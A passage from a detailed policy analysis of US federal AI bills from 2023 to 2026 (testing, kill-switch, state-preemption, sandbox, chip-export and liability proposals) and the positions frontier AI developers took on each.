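S. 2938 is milder than the licensing Altman proposed in 2023 in that the Energy Department could not clearly refuse or withdraw permission, as a licensing agency could. But it is harsher on access to model weights, which Altman had not offered to give the government. He wrote in his 2023 testimony that OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, partly to protect its intellectual property. S. 2938 also contains no promise to keep companies' material confidential and nothing like the ban on regulatory use in the 2024 House bill. A company could have sincerely supported licensing and still found these terms unacceptable.

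Groups that worry about severe risks from AI liked the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation published an approving notice, MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which finds a handful of small problems but says the bill looks great overall. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or any of their trade associations took a public position on the bill.

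Developers had little need to take a public position on the bill. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no further action by June 2026. Opponents could leave the bill in committee, while a company that backed it would have lost goodwill with Cruz for no obvious benefit.

### The bills of summer 2026

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, announced a package of AI bills on 21 July 2026. Its main bill on frontier models was the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, which he introduced as S. 5061. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reports that the bill would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment and create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents.

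The National Security Agency (NSA) would do the testing. Developers would have to give it access to a frontier model at least 21 days in advance, according to the law firm King & Spalding. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* adds that developers would have to register each model and hand over its weights, and that those that failed to comply would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The bill would also set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST, a public registry of models and a place for the NSA to run its tests.

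The minimum fine in Warner's bill is low for companies of this size, and on its own would hardly deter a developer in a hurry. A developer that put a model on sale without giving the 21 days' access, then complied three weeks later, might owe as little as $2.1 million, compared with at least $21 million under S. 2938. A court could impose more under either bill. King & Spalding and PolicyRisk both describe a duty to give the NSA access, but not a power for the NSA to block a release.

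Another bill in the package, the SAFE AI Act, would have NIST lead a testing process for AI models and would bar federal agencies from buying AI systems capable of generating sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). A developer willing to lose federal customers could ignore that condition.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, came two days after Warner's announcement. The Framework (2026), a newsletter on AI policy, describes it as a bipartisan bill by Ted Lieu and a colleague named Moran, introduced days after the Hugging Face break-in. Its name suggests a stop power, but the effect of any such bill depends on who could order a shutdown and on what evidence. If a federal agency could, it would have a veto over models already in use, whereas if the decision were left to the company, the law would only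 ensure that a shutdown mechanism existed.

The AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill with a similar purpose written by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and leave its use to the company. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul thought Congress should understand the technology better first, and that an open-ended mandate might reach search engines or the software that doctors use to check prescriptions. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the subject, but Kennedy refused because he expected another study to cause delay.

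Three years earlier, Microsoft had made a proposal that would address Paul's objection. Smith's safety brakes would also have let people shut a system down, but they would have been required only for systems that regulators had listed, all of them controlling critical infrastructure. Software for checking prescriptions would probably not have needed one. It is unconfirmed whether Microsoft suggested this to Kennedy or Paul in 2026, or took any position on Kennedy's bill.

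Warner tried the same shortcut on 29 September with another of his bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would reportedly create an AI Safety Board with access to new models 45 days before release, more than twice as long as the NSA would get under S. 5061. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Two days later Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, but he expected Congress not to return until after the November elections. Cruz's objection matched his opening speech at the 2025 hearing, where he warned against letting even supposedly benign regulation stifle innovation.

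Unanimous consent involves no recorded vote, so nobody has to ask OpenAI or Google whether the bill should pass, and companies can easily avoid taking a position. Paul's and Cruz's objections are not evidence that any company was behind them.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed the most drastic measure, a ban on superintelligence. It is unconfirmed whether they have formally introduced it. Such a ban would need a workable definition, and one like that in S. 2938 could be awkward for the companies. Altman testified in 2023 that OpenAI exists to ensure that "artificial general intelligence" benefits everyone, a term that usually means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Such a system would meet one of the three conditions in S. 2938, and a second if it could also work independently for long periods.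 Whether it counted as superintelligence would then depend on whether it could potentially change itself in ways that escaped human control, which a developer and a regulator could dispute for years.

| Proposal | What the government would get | Formal status |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | An independent body that licenses high-risk AI | Outline, September 2023 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department tests; no release without cooperation | S. 2938, introduced September 2025 |
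| Secure AI Development Act | NSA access at least 21 days ahead | S. 5061, introduced July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unconfirmed | H.R. 9917, introduced July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | No switch of its own; the company keeps it | Blocked in the Senate, 16 September 2026 |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Reportedly a safety board with 45 days' access | Blocked in the Senate, 29 September 2026 |
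| Sanders-Casar proposal | A ban on superintelligence | Introduction unconfirmed |

It is also unconfirmed whether any of the five developers or their associations took a public position on the 2026 proposals in this table. The companies' representatives may have spoken privately with Warner's or Lieu's staff, as lobbyists normally do when a bill affects their employers, but no named source has publicly described such talks.

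### Review without a statute

While these bills were pending, the Trump administration began to review models before release without new legislation. In early June 2026 the president signed an executive order asking frontier developers to submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) judged in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the order, though formally voluntary, went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry.

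The government also showed that month that it could stop a release, when it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to revisit the matter. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology firm sued.

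OpenAI cooperated with the review. Altman told CNBC on 9 July that the company had made "many changes" during its discussions with the administration before it released GPT-5.6 to the public, according to Fortune (2026). He did not describe the changes. He called the talks a "collaborative back and forth" and said the commerce and treasury secretaries took part. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that in early September he called the voluntary review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, a "productive process". He had reason to be polite, because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was interviewing him on stage.

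Still, these remarks help explain what Altman objected to in 2025. He said officials had discussed a finished model with OpenAI for weeks, and that OpenAI had changed its plans or its product as a result. That comes close in practice to the prior approval he had called disastrous. The main legal difference is that OpenAI could in theory have refused. He appears willing to let the government examine a model before release as long as the law doesn't give it the final say.

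The executive order invites developers to submit models up to 30 days before even a limited release, while Warner's bill, S. 5061, would require 21 days. A company that takes part in the voluntary review therefore has little basis for objecting that the bill would make it wait much longer. It is more likely to object to the fines, to handing its weights to an intelligence agency, and to losing its freedom to negotiate each case. These objections are reasonable, but they are different from Altman's 2025 warning about losing speed.

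### What the companies will accept from government

At least three of the five developers have publicly supported compulsory checks on advanced AI. OpenAI and Microsoft did so in 2023, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the June 2026 executive order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. Leaving aside the FRONTIER Act's suspension power, none of the three is confirmed to have endorsed a federal bill under which the government would run its own compulsory tests or could veto a release. Microsoft's Brad Smith came closest when he supported an outline for a bill.

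The companies' proposals have also shifted from government to third-party examiners. In 2023 Altman and Smith spoke of a licensing agency. Amodei's 2026 proposal assigned testing to third parties, and the White House accord of September relies on outside auditors. King & Spalding noted reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had discussed with industry a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Third parties can be strict examiners, and more competent than some officials, but companies have more influence over a private body, particularly if they pay for it or can choose among several.

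Altman opposes prior approval on the grounds that America might lose the AI race, which is the only reason for opposing it that any of the five has clearly given in public. The argument has some force, because a slow or understaffed agency could hold back American models for months while foreign ones improved. But it is much stronger against an approval process with no time limit than against a three-week review, and Altman has not said whether he would accept a short compulsory review.

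The companies have one good reason to want a statute. In June 2026, export controls cut off public access to two Anthropic models, and members of Congress could not identify the legal basis for those controls. A law could limit such power by setting a deadline for the government's decision, requiring it to give reasons, and letting the company appeal to a court. In return, the developer would accept that the government could sometimes refuse approval. S. 2938 includes neither a deadline nor an appeal, and it is not known whether any developer has asked its sponsors to add them.

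## Overriding state AI laws: the 2025 moratorium and its successors

In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their AI laws. Unlike the licensing and testing bills, it would have given federal officials no new power over developers, who would have gained preemption without accepting any duty in return. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic opposed it under its own name and OpenAI lobbied publicly for a moratorium, while the evidence about Google, Meta and Microsoft comes mostly from a trade association and unnamed sources.

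### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The moratorium was one clause of the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending package that carried much of President Trump's agenda. The House version, quoted by the law firm Proskauer, covered "any law or regulation" that limited, restricted or otherwise regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could have kept their AI laws and passed new ones, but they could not have enforced them for ten years. A late change exempted laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

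The clause applied to far more than frontier models because it covered automated decision systems, which can include programs that screen job applicants. Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group, argues that it would also have curtailed local limits on data centres.

The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, so one switched vote could have defeated it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it but later said she would have voted no had she known about the AI clause, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package*.

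Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. The Byrd rule keeps provisions with no real budgetary purpose out of such bills, and a plain ban on state laws looked vulnerable. Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chairman, therefore tied the ban to federal funding. Under the text he released on 5 June, a state had to pause its AI rules to get a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

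Senators then disagreed about how much money a state would risk. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* that his revised wording reached all $42 billion of the federal broadband programme, which few states could afford to refuse. Americans for Tax Reform, although it supported the moratorium, also described access to the broadband programme as conditional on compliance. The Texas Tribune reported that even Texas's share of the $500 million would probably have been in jeopardy, because the governor of Cruz's own state had just signed a broad AI law.

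The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the condition, but several Republicans still objected. At the end of June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, produced a new version that shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some laws protecting children, artists and workers. The consumer group Public Citizen wrote in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) that the new language "fixes nothing". Blackburn also turned against the final version, and early on 1 July the Senate voted to remove the moratorium from the package, which Trump signed three days later.

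Only one senator voted to keep the moratorium clause, but that margin exaggerates the opposition to it. In September, Cruz said he was working closely with the White House on another attempt.

### What OpenAI and Google had asked for

OpenAI and Google had both asked for federal preemption of state AI laws before the House acted. In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan, a programme for federal AI policy, and both companies made the request in comments dated 13 March.

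Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed that AI companies could volunteer to work with the federal government, which would test models and study their risks. In return, participants would get an easier route to government contracts, classified intelligence about threats, and protection from state rules "that focus on frontier model security". His example of such rules was SB 1047, a California bill on severe risks from large models that the governor had vetoed in 2024. Lehane also complained of 781 AI bills in the states that year, a figure that counts bills introduced rather than laws in force.

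The scheme was in outline a bargain, because only companies that took part would get the protection. But the burden on them was slight. Participation would be "purely voluntary", and Fortune (2025) noted that most of the leading AI firms had already volunteered for such testing under President Biden. Fortune also reported that OpenAI did not want federal legislation, which cannot be quite right, since a footnote in Lehane's comment acknowledges that preemption would need an act of Congress. OpenAI wanted a federal law that would override state laws while letting developers decide whether to participate in the scheme.

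Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked the administration to support preemption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models". Google wanted a unified national framework centred on national security. One heading in the response is broader. It calls for federal legislation against a patchwork of state laws "especially for frontier AI development", which implies that other state AI laws might be preempted too. The request named no duty that Google would accept in exchange.

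OpenAI's and Google's proposals were both narrower than the moratorium. A state law on the use of AI in hiring would have remained enforceable under OpenAI's proposal and probably under Google's, but under the House text only if it carried criminal penalties. OpenAI also wanted to protect only the companies that took part in its scheme, whereas the House text would have protected everyone. The companies' March comments therefore show that they supported preemption in principle, but not that they supported the text the House passed in May.

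It is unconfirmed whether Meta or Microsoft asked for preemption in their own comments. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that most of Meta's comments were about open models, which outsiders can download and build on. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* found a common desire for consistent regulation across the submissions, but that is too general to show what either company requested.

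### Positions on the moratorium itself

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the moratorium in the New York Times on 5 June, the day Cruz released his first text. Quartz quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He thought a ten-year freeze was reckless because he expected AI to change the world fundamentally within two years. He also objected that the moratorium would leave the country with neither state rules nor a national policy. He wanted Congress and the White House to create a federal transparency standard instead.

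Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, clearly opposed a particular measure under his own name and gave reasons. But he was criticising a ten-year freeze with nothing in its place, which left Anthropic free to accept preemption on other terms. He wrote before the five-year version existed, and it is unconfirmed whether Anthropic took a position on that version. His alternative would have required little extra work from Anthropic, which already published a safety policy and test results for its models.

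*The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* reports that OpenAI, by contrast, lobbied publicly for a moratorium on state laws, again citing SB 1047. In late June, as senators prepared to vote on amendments, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the "current patchwork approach" was not working, according to TechCrunch. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI endorsed either chamber's wording. The evidence therefore shows that OpenAI supported a moratorium in principle, though Lehane expressed that support when only one such measure was close to becoming law.

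Google, Meta and Microsoft said little in public. On 18 June the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that lobbyists for those three companies and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year ban (PYMNTS, *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*). None of the four would comment, according to AppleInsider.

The best evidence about them comes from Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs INCOMPAS, a trade association that all four belong to. He lobbied for the moratorium on his members' behalf and publicly called it "the right policy at the right time". He is a named source, but he was not speaking for any one member.

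The Guardian reported Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, as saying that Trump's plan to ban state regulation would "hold us back". Three days later the paper changed its headline to *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*. His remarks show that a senior figure at Microsoft saw value in regulation, but they don't establish the company's position on the moratorium.

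| Developer | Preemption in its March 2025 comment | The moratorium, May to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requested, for frontier security laws and participating firms | Lobbied publicly for a moratorium; endorsement of the wording unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Opposed the ten-year version |
| Google | Requested, for laws affecting frontier models | INCOMPAS lobbied for it; company declined to comment |
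| Meta | Unconfirmed | INCOMPAS lobbied for it; company declined to comment |
| Microsoft | Unconfirmed | INCOMPAS lobbied for it; company declined to comment |

The campaign continued after the defeat. By 21 August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing both the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). That autumn Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained that roughly 1,100 state bills would create a patchwork that companies would find difficult to comply with. He made the remarks in Axios' *Inside the AI race*, an interview published as sponsored content, and was not endorsing a bill.

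### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

Cruz released a draft of his next bill, the SANDBOX Act, on 10 September 2025. It would let a company ask for a waiver from a federal regulation that hinders its AI product. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme.

An applicant would have to explain how the waiver would help customers, make the business more efficient, create jobs or advance AI. It would also have to list the foreseeable risks and argue that the benefits outweighed them. An agency approving the waiver would have to identify how consumers would stay protected. Each waiver would last two years, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, and a company could hold one for up to ten years in total. The company would have to report harmful incidents, and consumers would keep their right to sue for damages.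 Every year the White House office would ask Congress to amend or repeal rules that the waivers had shown to be unnecessary.

If, for example, a federal rule required a person to review every refusal of a certain kind of insurance claim, an AI company could apply to let its software refuse those claims without that review for two years. If the company reported no harm, the office might ask Congress to repeal the rule. But the bill defines economic risk as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, so a wrongly refused payment might not count as harm.

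The waivers were also unusually long. Sophie Tomlinson of the Datasphere Initiative, a research group that studies such schemes, said most run for six months to a year, according to Roll Call's *Cruz ‘sandbox’ plan for AI draws support, detractors*.

NetChoice, an association that Roll Call described as representing Google and Meta, among others, praised the bill by name as a "forward-looking framework". Bloomberg Government's *Cruz AI Bill Takes Shape With Light-Touch Policy Backed by Tech* (2025) described the draft as reflecting a push by leading technology companies and predicted that Meta and OpenAI would benefit. It is unconfirmed whether any of the five developers endorsed the bill. OpenAI's March comment supported the general idea by asking for a sandbox for start-ups, but it came six months before Cruz's text appeared.

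An industry lobbyist, speaking anonymously, told Roll Call that the bill would mainly help companies that deploy AI, and that developers worried more about state rules. This is plausible despite the lobbyist's anonymity, because a hospital or bank that uses AI must follow many federal rules it might want waived, while in 2025 federal law placed few duties on the training of a frontier model. Josh Hawley, a Republican who opposed both the moratorium and the sandbox, made the argument more bluntly, saying the companies were already doing whatever they wanted.

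### The defence bill, the executive order and the White House framework

The same lobbyist described looking at every bill that might advance before the end of 2025. In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly backed the idea the next day, according to the Center for American Progress. Congress passes a defence bill every year, and few members will vote it down over one clause. But Republicans could not get agreement on the preemption language, and the bill became law in December without it.

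Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws that same month. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too onerous. It also directed officials to prepare a legislative proposal for Congress.

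The White House published that proposal, a national framework for AI legislation, in March 2026. It recommended that Congress preempt state laws that conflict with a national strategy of AI dominance, and said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted by Common Dreams. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, called the framework "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech", but no draft or named participant has confirmed that a developer wrote any of it. The framework has no legal force, but lawyers on a webinar published by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expected it to shape federal legislation for months or years.

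It is unconfirmed whether any of the five developers endorsed the defence-bill proposal, the executive order or the framework. A company could benefit from all three without publicly supporting them, because the president was already arguing for them.

Lawmakers who tried again in 2026 offered new federal rules in return for preemption. By June, Blackburn was working with the White House and technology leaders on a package with limited preemption, according to the consultancy FGS Global. It would also include the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with unauthorised digital copies of people. The June draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan combined three years of preemption with federal duties for frontier developers.

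### Political money

Election spending can reveal preferences that companies avoid stating in letters. Much of the spending in this dispute has gone through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry group at the time, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The group favours one national framework over separate state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. Brockman gave in his own name, so his donation is evidence of what one of OpenAI's leaders wanted and is not a company donation.

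Meta spends directly through political committees it set up itself. One covers California, and in September 2025 the company announced another for state races around the country, with funding in the tens of millions of dollars. Brian Rice, a Meta vice president, said the new committee would support state candidates "who embrace AI development", according to *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount*. Meta seems to be preparing for the possibility that preemption fails, since state legislators would matter much less to it if it were confident that Congress would soon override them.

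In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action and announced the gift. The group supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes preemption unless Congress adopts stronger protections. The gift was more than six times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025. It closely matches the position in Amodei's 2025 article and is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to act on that position.

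None of this money is tied to a bill, and a donor may also care about taxes or energy, or may just want access to the winning candidate. Still, the spending shows that OpenAI's president and Anthropic were funding efforts to achieve opposite outcomes on state law, and that each thought the question was very important.

### What preemption is worth to the companies

Preemption of state AI laws looks like the benefit most likely to persuade developers to accept federal duties. OpenAI included it as part of the reward in its own proposal, and industry lobbyists were looking for another bill to attach it to within months of the moratorium's 99–1 defeat in the Senate.

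In 2025, however, most of the industry sought preemption without offering anything in return. A company has no reason to offer concessions for something Congress may give away, so this doesn't prove that Google or Meta would refuse to make them later. But it does weaken the common claim that developers wanted preemption mainly to replace fifty sets of rules with a single national standard, because the moratorium contained no standard. A company that mainly wanted one could have opposed the text, as Amodei did, or made its support conditional on adding a standard.

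Suspending state laws first would have removed developers' main reason to help Cruz pass the AI legislation he said he intended to introduce, because ten years of protection would have let them wait. This weakens a reply that supporters could make, that the moratorium would have given Congress time to write a national standard.

After the Senate vote, a plain ban had little chance of passing, and anyone who wanted preemption had to offer Congress something in return. A company's response to the 2026 packages is therefore better evidence of what it would give up for preemption than anything it said about the moratorium. Anthropic will probably negotiate differently from the others, because it has treated a federal standard as something it wants, while OpenAI's March 2025 proposal treated relief from state law as the reward for cooperating at all.

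The executive order makes such a trade less urgent. If the Justice Department persuades courts to strike down state laws, or the threat of a lawsuit discourages legislators from passing them, developers get some of the benefit without accepting any duty. But they still need Congress for protection that outlasts the administration, because courts may rule for the states and the next president can revoke the order.

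## Chip exports, liability and sharing risk information

The 2025 moratorium would have placed no burden on developers. Narrower bills on chip exports, liability and antitrust would each burden different firms, so developers' positions on them help test the common complaint that AI developers endorse a specific bill only when the burden falls on someone else.

### The GAIN AI Act

Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that train and run AI models. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have required Nvidia and other chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. To get an export licence, a chipmaker would have had to certify that it had met US demand, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*. *Senate Bipartisan Bill Proposes US Access to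 Advanced AI Chips* (Smith, 2025) describes this as a right of first refusal for American companies, start-ups and universities.

In a shortage, that rule would work much like a ban. If American buyers wanted 120,000 of a chip and Nvidia could make only 100,000, China would get none. Supporters wanted this result. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Hates the GAIN AI Act* that with supply so tight, every advanced chip sold abroad was one that American researchers could not use.

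The bill split the technology industry. In 2025, Reuters relayed a press report, which it could not immediately verify, that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and Anthropic also backed it. According to the report, officials at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that they supported it too, while Meta and Google had taken no position. Whether OpenAI took a position is unconfirmed, though it was calling for strict limits on chip sales to China at the time.

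The companies that backed the bill stood to gain from it. Microsoft and Amazon buy chips for their data centres and would have had priority over Chinese buyers. They and Anthropic also favoured a clause that would have let "trusted entities" export chips without a government licence, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). That would have made it easier for cloud companies to equip data centres abroad. The bill would also have improved Anthropic's chances of getting chips and reduced those of its Chinese competitors.

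Nvidia and its smaller competitor AMD would have borne most of the cost in lost sales. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would cover even older chips, including some Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. In a letter to Congress dated 8 September 2025, the trade association ITI also opposed burdensome limits on chip exports. ITI (2025) described the letter as its members' collective opinion, not the position of any one member.

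The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill. The House version of the defence bill had no such provision, as Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* notes. By 20 November, White House officials were urging members of Congress to reject the act, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Negotiators then left the act out of the final defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had sponsored it with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. He later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

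Part of the idea survived in a January 2026 Commerce Department regulation that made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Exporters had to certify that US supply was sufficient and that production for China would not take manufacturing capacity from American users. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets out these conditions.

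### The chip bills of 2026

Three chip bills then became candidates for inclusion in the next defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875, would limit sales of the most powerful chips to countries of concern and let Congress block export licences through a process modelled on its review of major foreign arms sales. The Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location and exporters to report credible signs that a chip had been diverted. The MATCH Act would press allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to stop selling chipmaking machines to China.

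The first two bills had little opposition in committee. American Compass, a conservative policy group that supports all three bills, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March. The Senate included the AI OVERWATCH Act in its defence bill in July, and that bill came to include the other two as well.

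In early September ITI asked the armed services committees of both chambers to remove all three bills. Anthropic, which supported them, quit the association. Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026) quotes an ITI spokesperson confirming that this disagreement was the reason and calling opposition to the bills a "broad consensus position" among members. Few positions that developers have taken on federal bills are as firm. Anthropic supported the three bills when most of the industry opposed them, and it gave up some influence by leaving an association that had helped it on other bills, such as the one to codify the AI Safety Institute.

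Google and OpenAI belong to ITI, according to Axios, and there is no sign that either resigned, but membership does not establish that they opposed the bills. Google has a reason to be wary of such limits because it designs its own AI chips. A related bill of December 2025, the Secure and Feasible Exports Act, would have halted export licences for chips above a certain power for at least 30 months. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) lists Google's chips among those affected. It is unconfirmed whether Google, Meta or Microsoft took its own position on the three bills.

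In comments to the administration in March 2025, OpenAI favoured tight limits on exports to China. The federal framework that the company put forward in June 2026 gave export controls only one line, which called for strengthening them, and left China out. On 20 October Politico reported, citing unnamed congressional aides and lobbyists, that OpenAI had stopped pushing for chip limits. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*, relays the report and notes how closely OpenAI and Nvidia had become tied. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre that OpenAI will lease in Ohio. One of the lobbyists gave another explanation, that nobody wanted to challenge President Trump at that moment.

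Three weeks later, OpenAI had reportedly changed its position. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, Bloomberg reported on 12 November, again from unnamed sources, that the company had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. OpenAI also published a policy blueprint supporting stronger controls on both in principle, arguing that an American lead in chips lets developers pace their work responsibly and gives governments more time to improve oversight. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has publicly endorsed any of the three bills by name.

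Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in those three weeks, so supporting chip limits carried less political risk in mid-November than in October. OpenAI had reportedly been considering the measures for months, and the timing may be a coincidence, but its support does not show that it would defend the limits if they were unpopular.

Nvidia's resistance also weakened. In late September it and AMD were reportedly pressing the administration to get the AI OVERWATCH provisions removed and the Chip Security Act changed, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own software for locating chips. It also signalled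 that it might support some government limits on exports, which The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls a notable shift.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three bills in the final defence bill, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still had to pass the package. The White House had opposed the bills in August, Semafor reported. The White House later gave technical advice on them and added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, but had not endorsed them by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

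The text of the AI OVERWATCH Act kept changing during the talks, so it matters when a company announced its support. According to Lau and colleagues, one version that lawmakers circulated in November would have permanently barred China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Eastland, writing in December, describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation beyond the H200. Anthropic announced its support in September, before these accounts described either version.

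Chipmakers and their tool suppliers would pay most of the costs. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October, and the Dutch toolmaker ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year. The bills would also affect AI companies, since cloud providers might have to track chips and turn away Chinese customers. Microsoft has more to lose from this than Anthropic because of its large cloud business.

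### The security case for chip limits

Supporters say the limits protect America's lead over China. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) lists four ways China is catching up: smuggling chips, renting them through foreign cloud services, making its own with tools from US allies, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The three bills address the first three fairly directly. They would also make current policy harder to reverse, since the Commerce Department can now loosen the rules on its own.

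Opponents reply that export limits can create the competitors they are meant to hold back. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He sees the same thing happening in chips, where Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The comparison is useful, but a country already determined to make its own chips may do so whether or not Nvidia can sell there, and the MATCH Act would restrict the tools it needs.

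In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that denying customers American technology could push them towards other suppliers and speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Later that year Microsoft reportedly backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have limited chip exports. The two positions are compatible, because Smith was talking about customers around the world and the Act was aimed at China and a few other countries. Both positions also suited Microsoft's business, since it buys chips in the US and sells cloud services abroad.

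### Liability for harm

The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, would put costs on developers by applying product liability to AI systems. Under ordinary product liability law, someone injured by a product can sue the manufacturer over a defective design or a missing warning, often without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a chatbot's design led it to give a user dangerous medical advice, the user could argue that the design was defective, as a driver could with faulty brakes. Courts would have to decide what counts as a defect in a system that can answer the same question in different ways.

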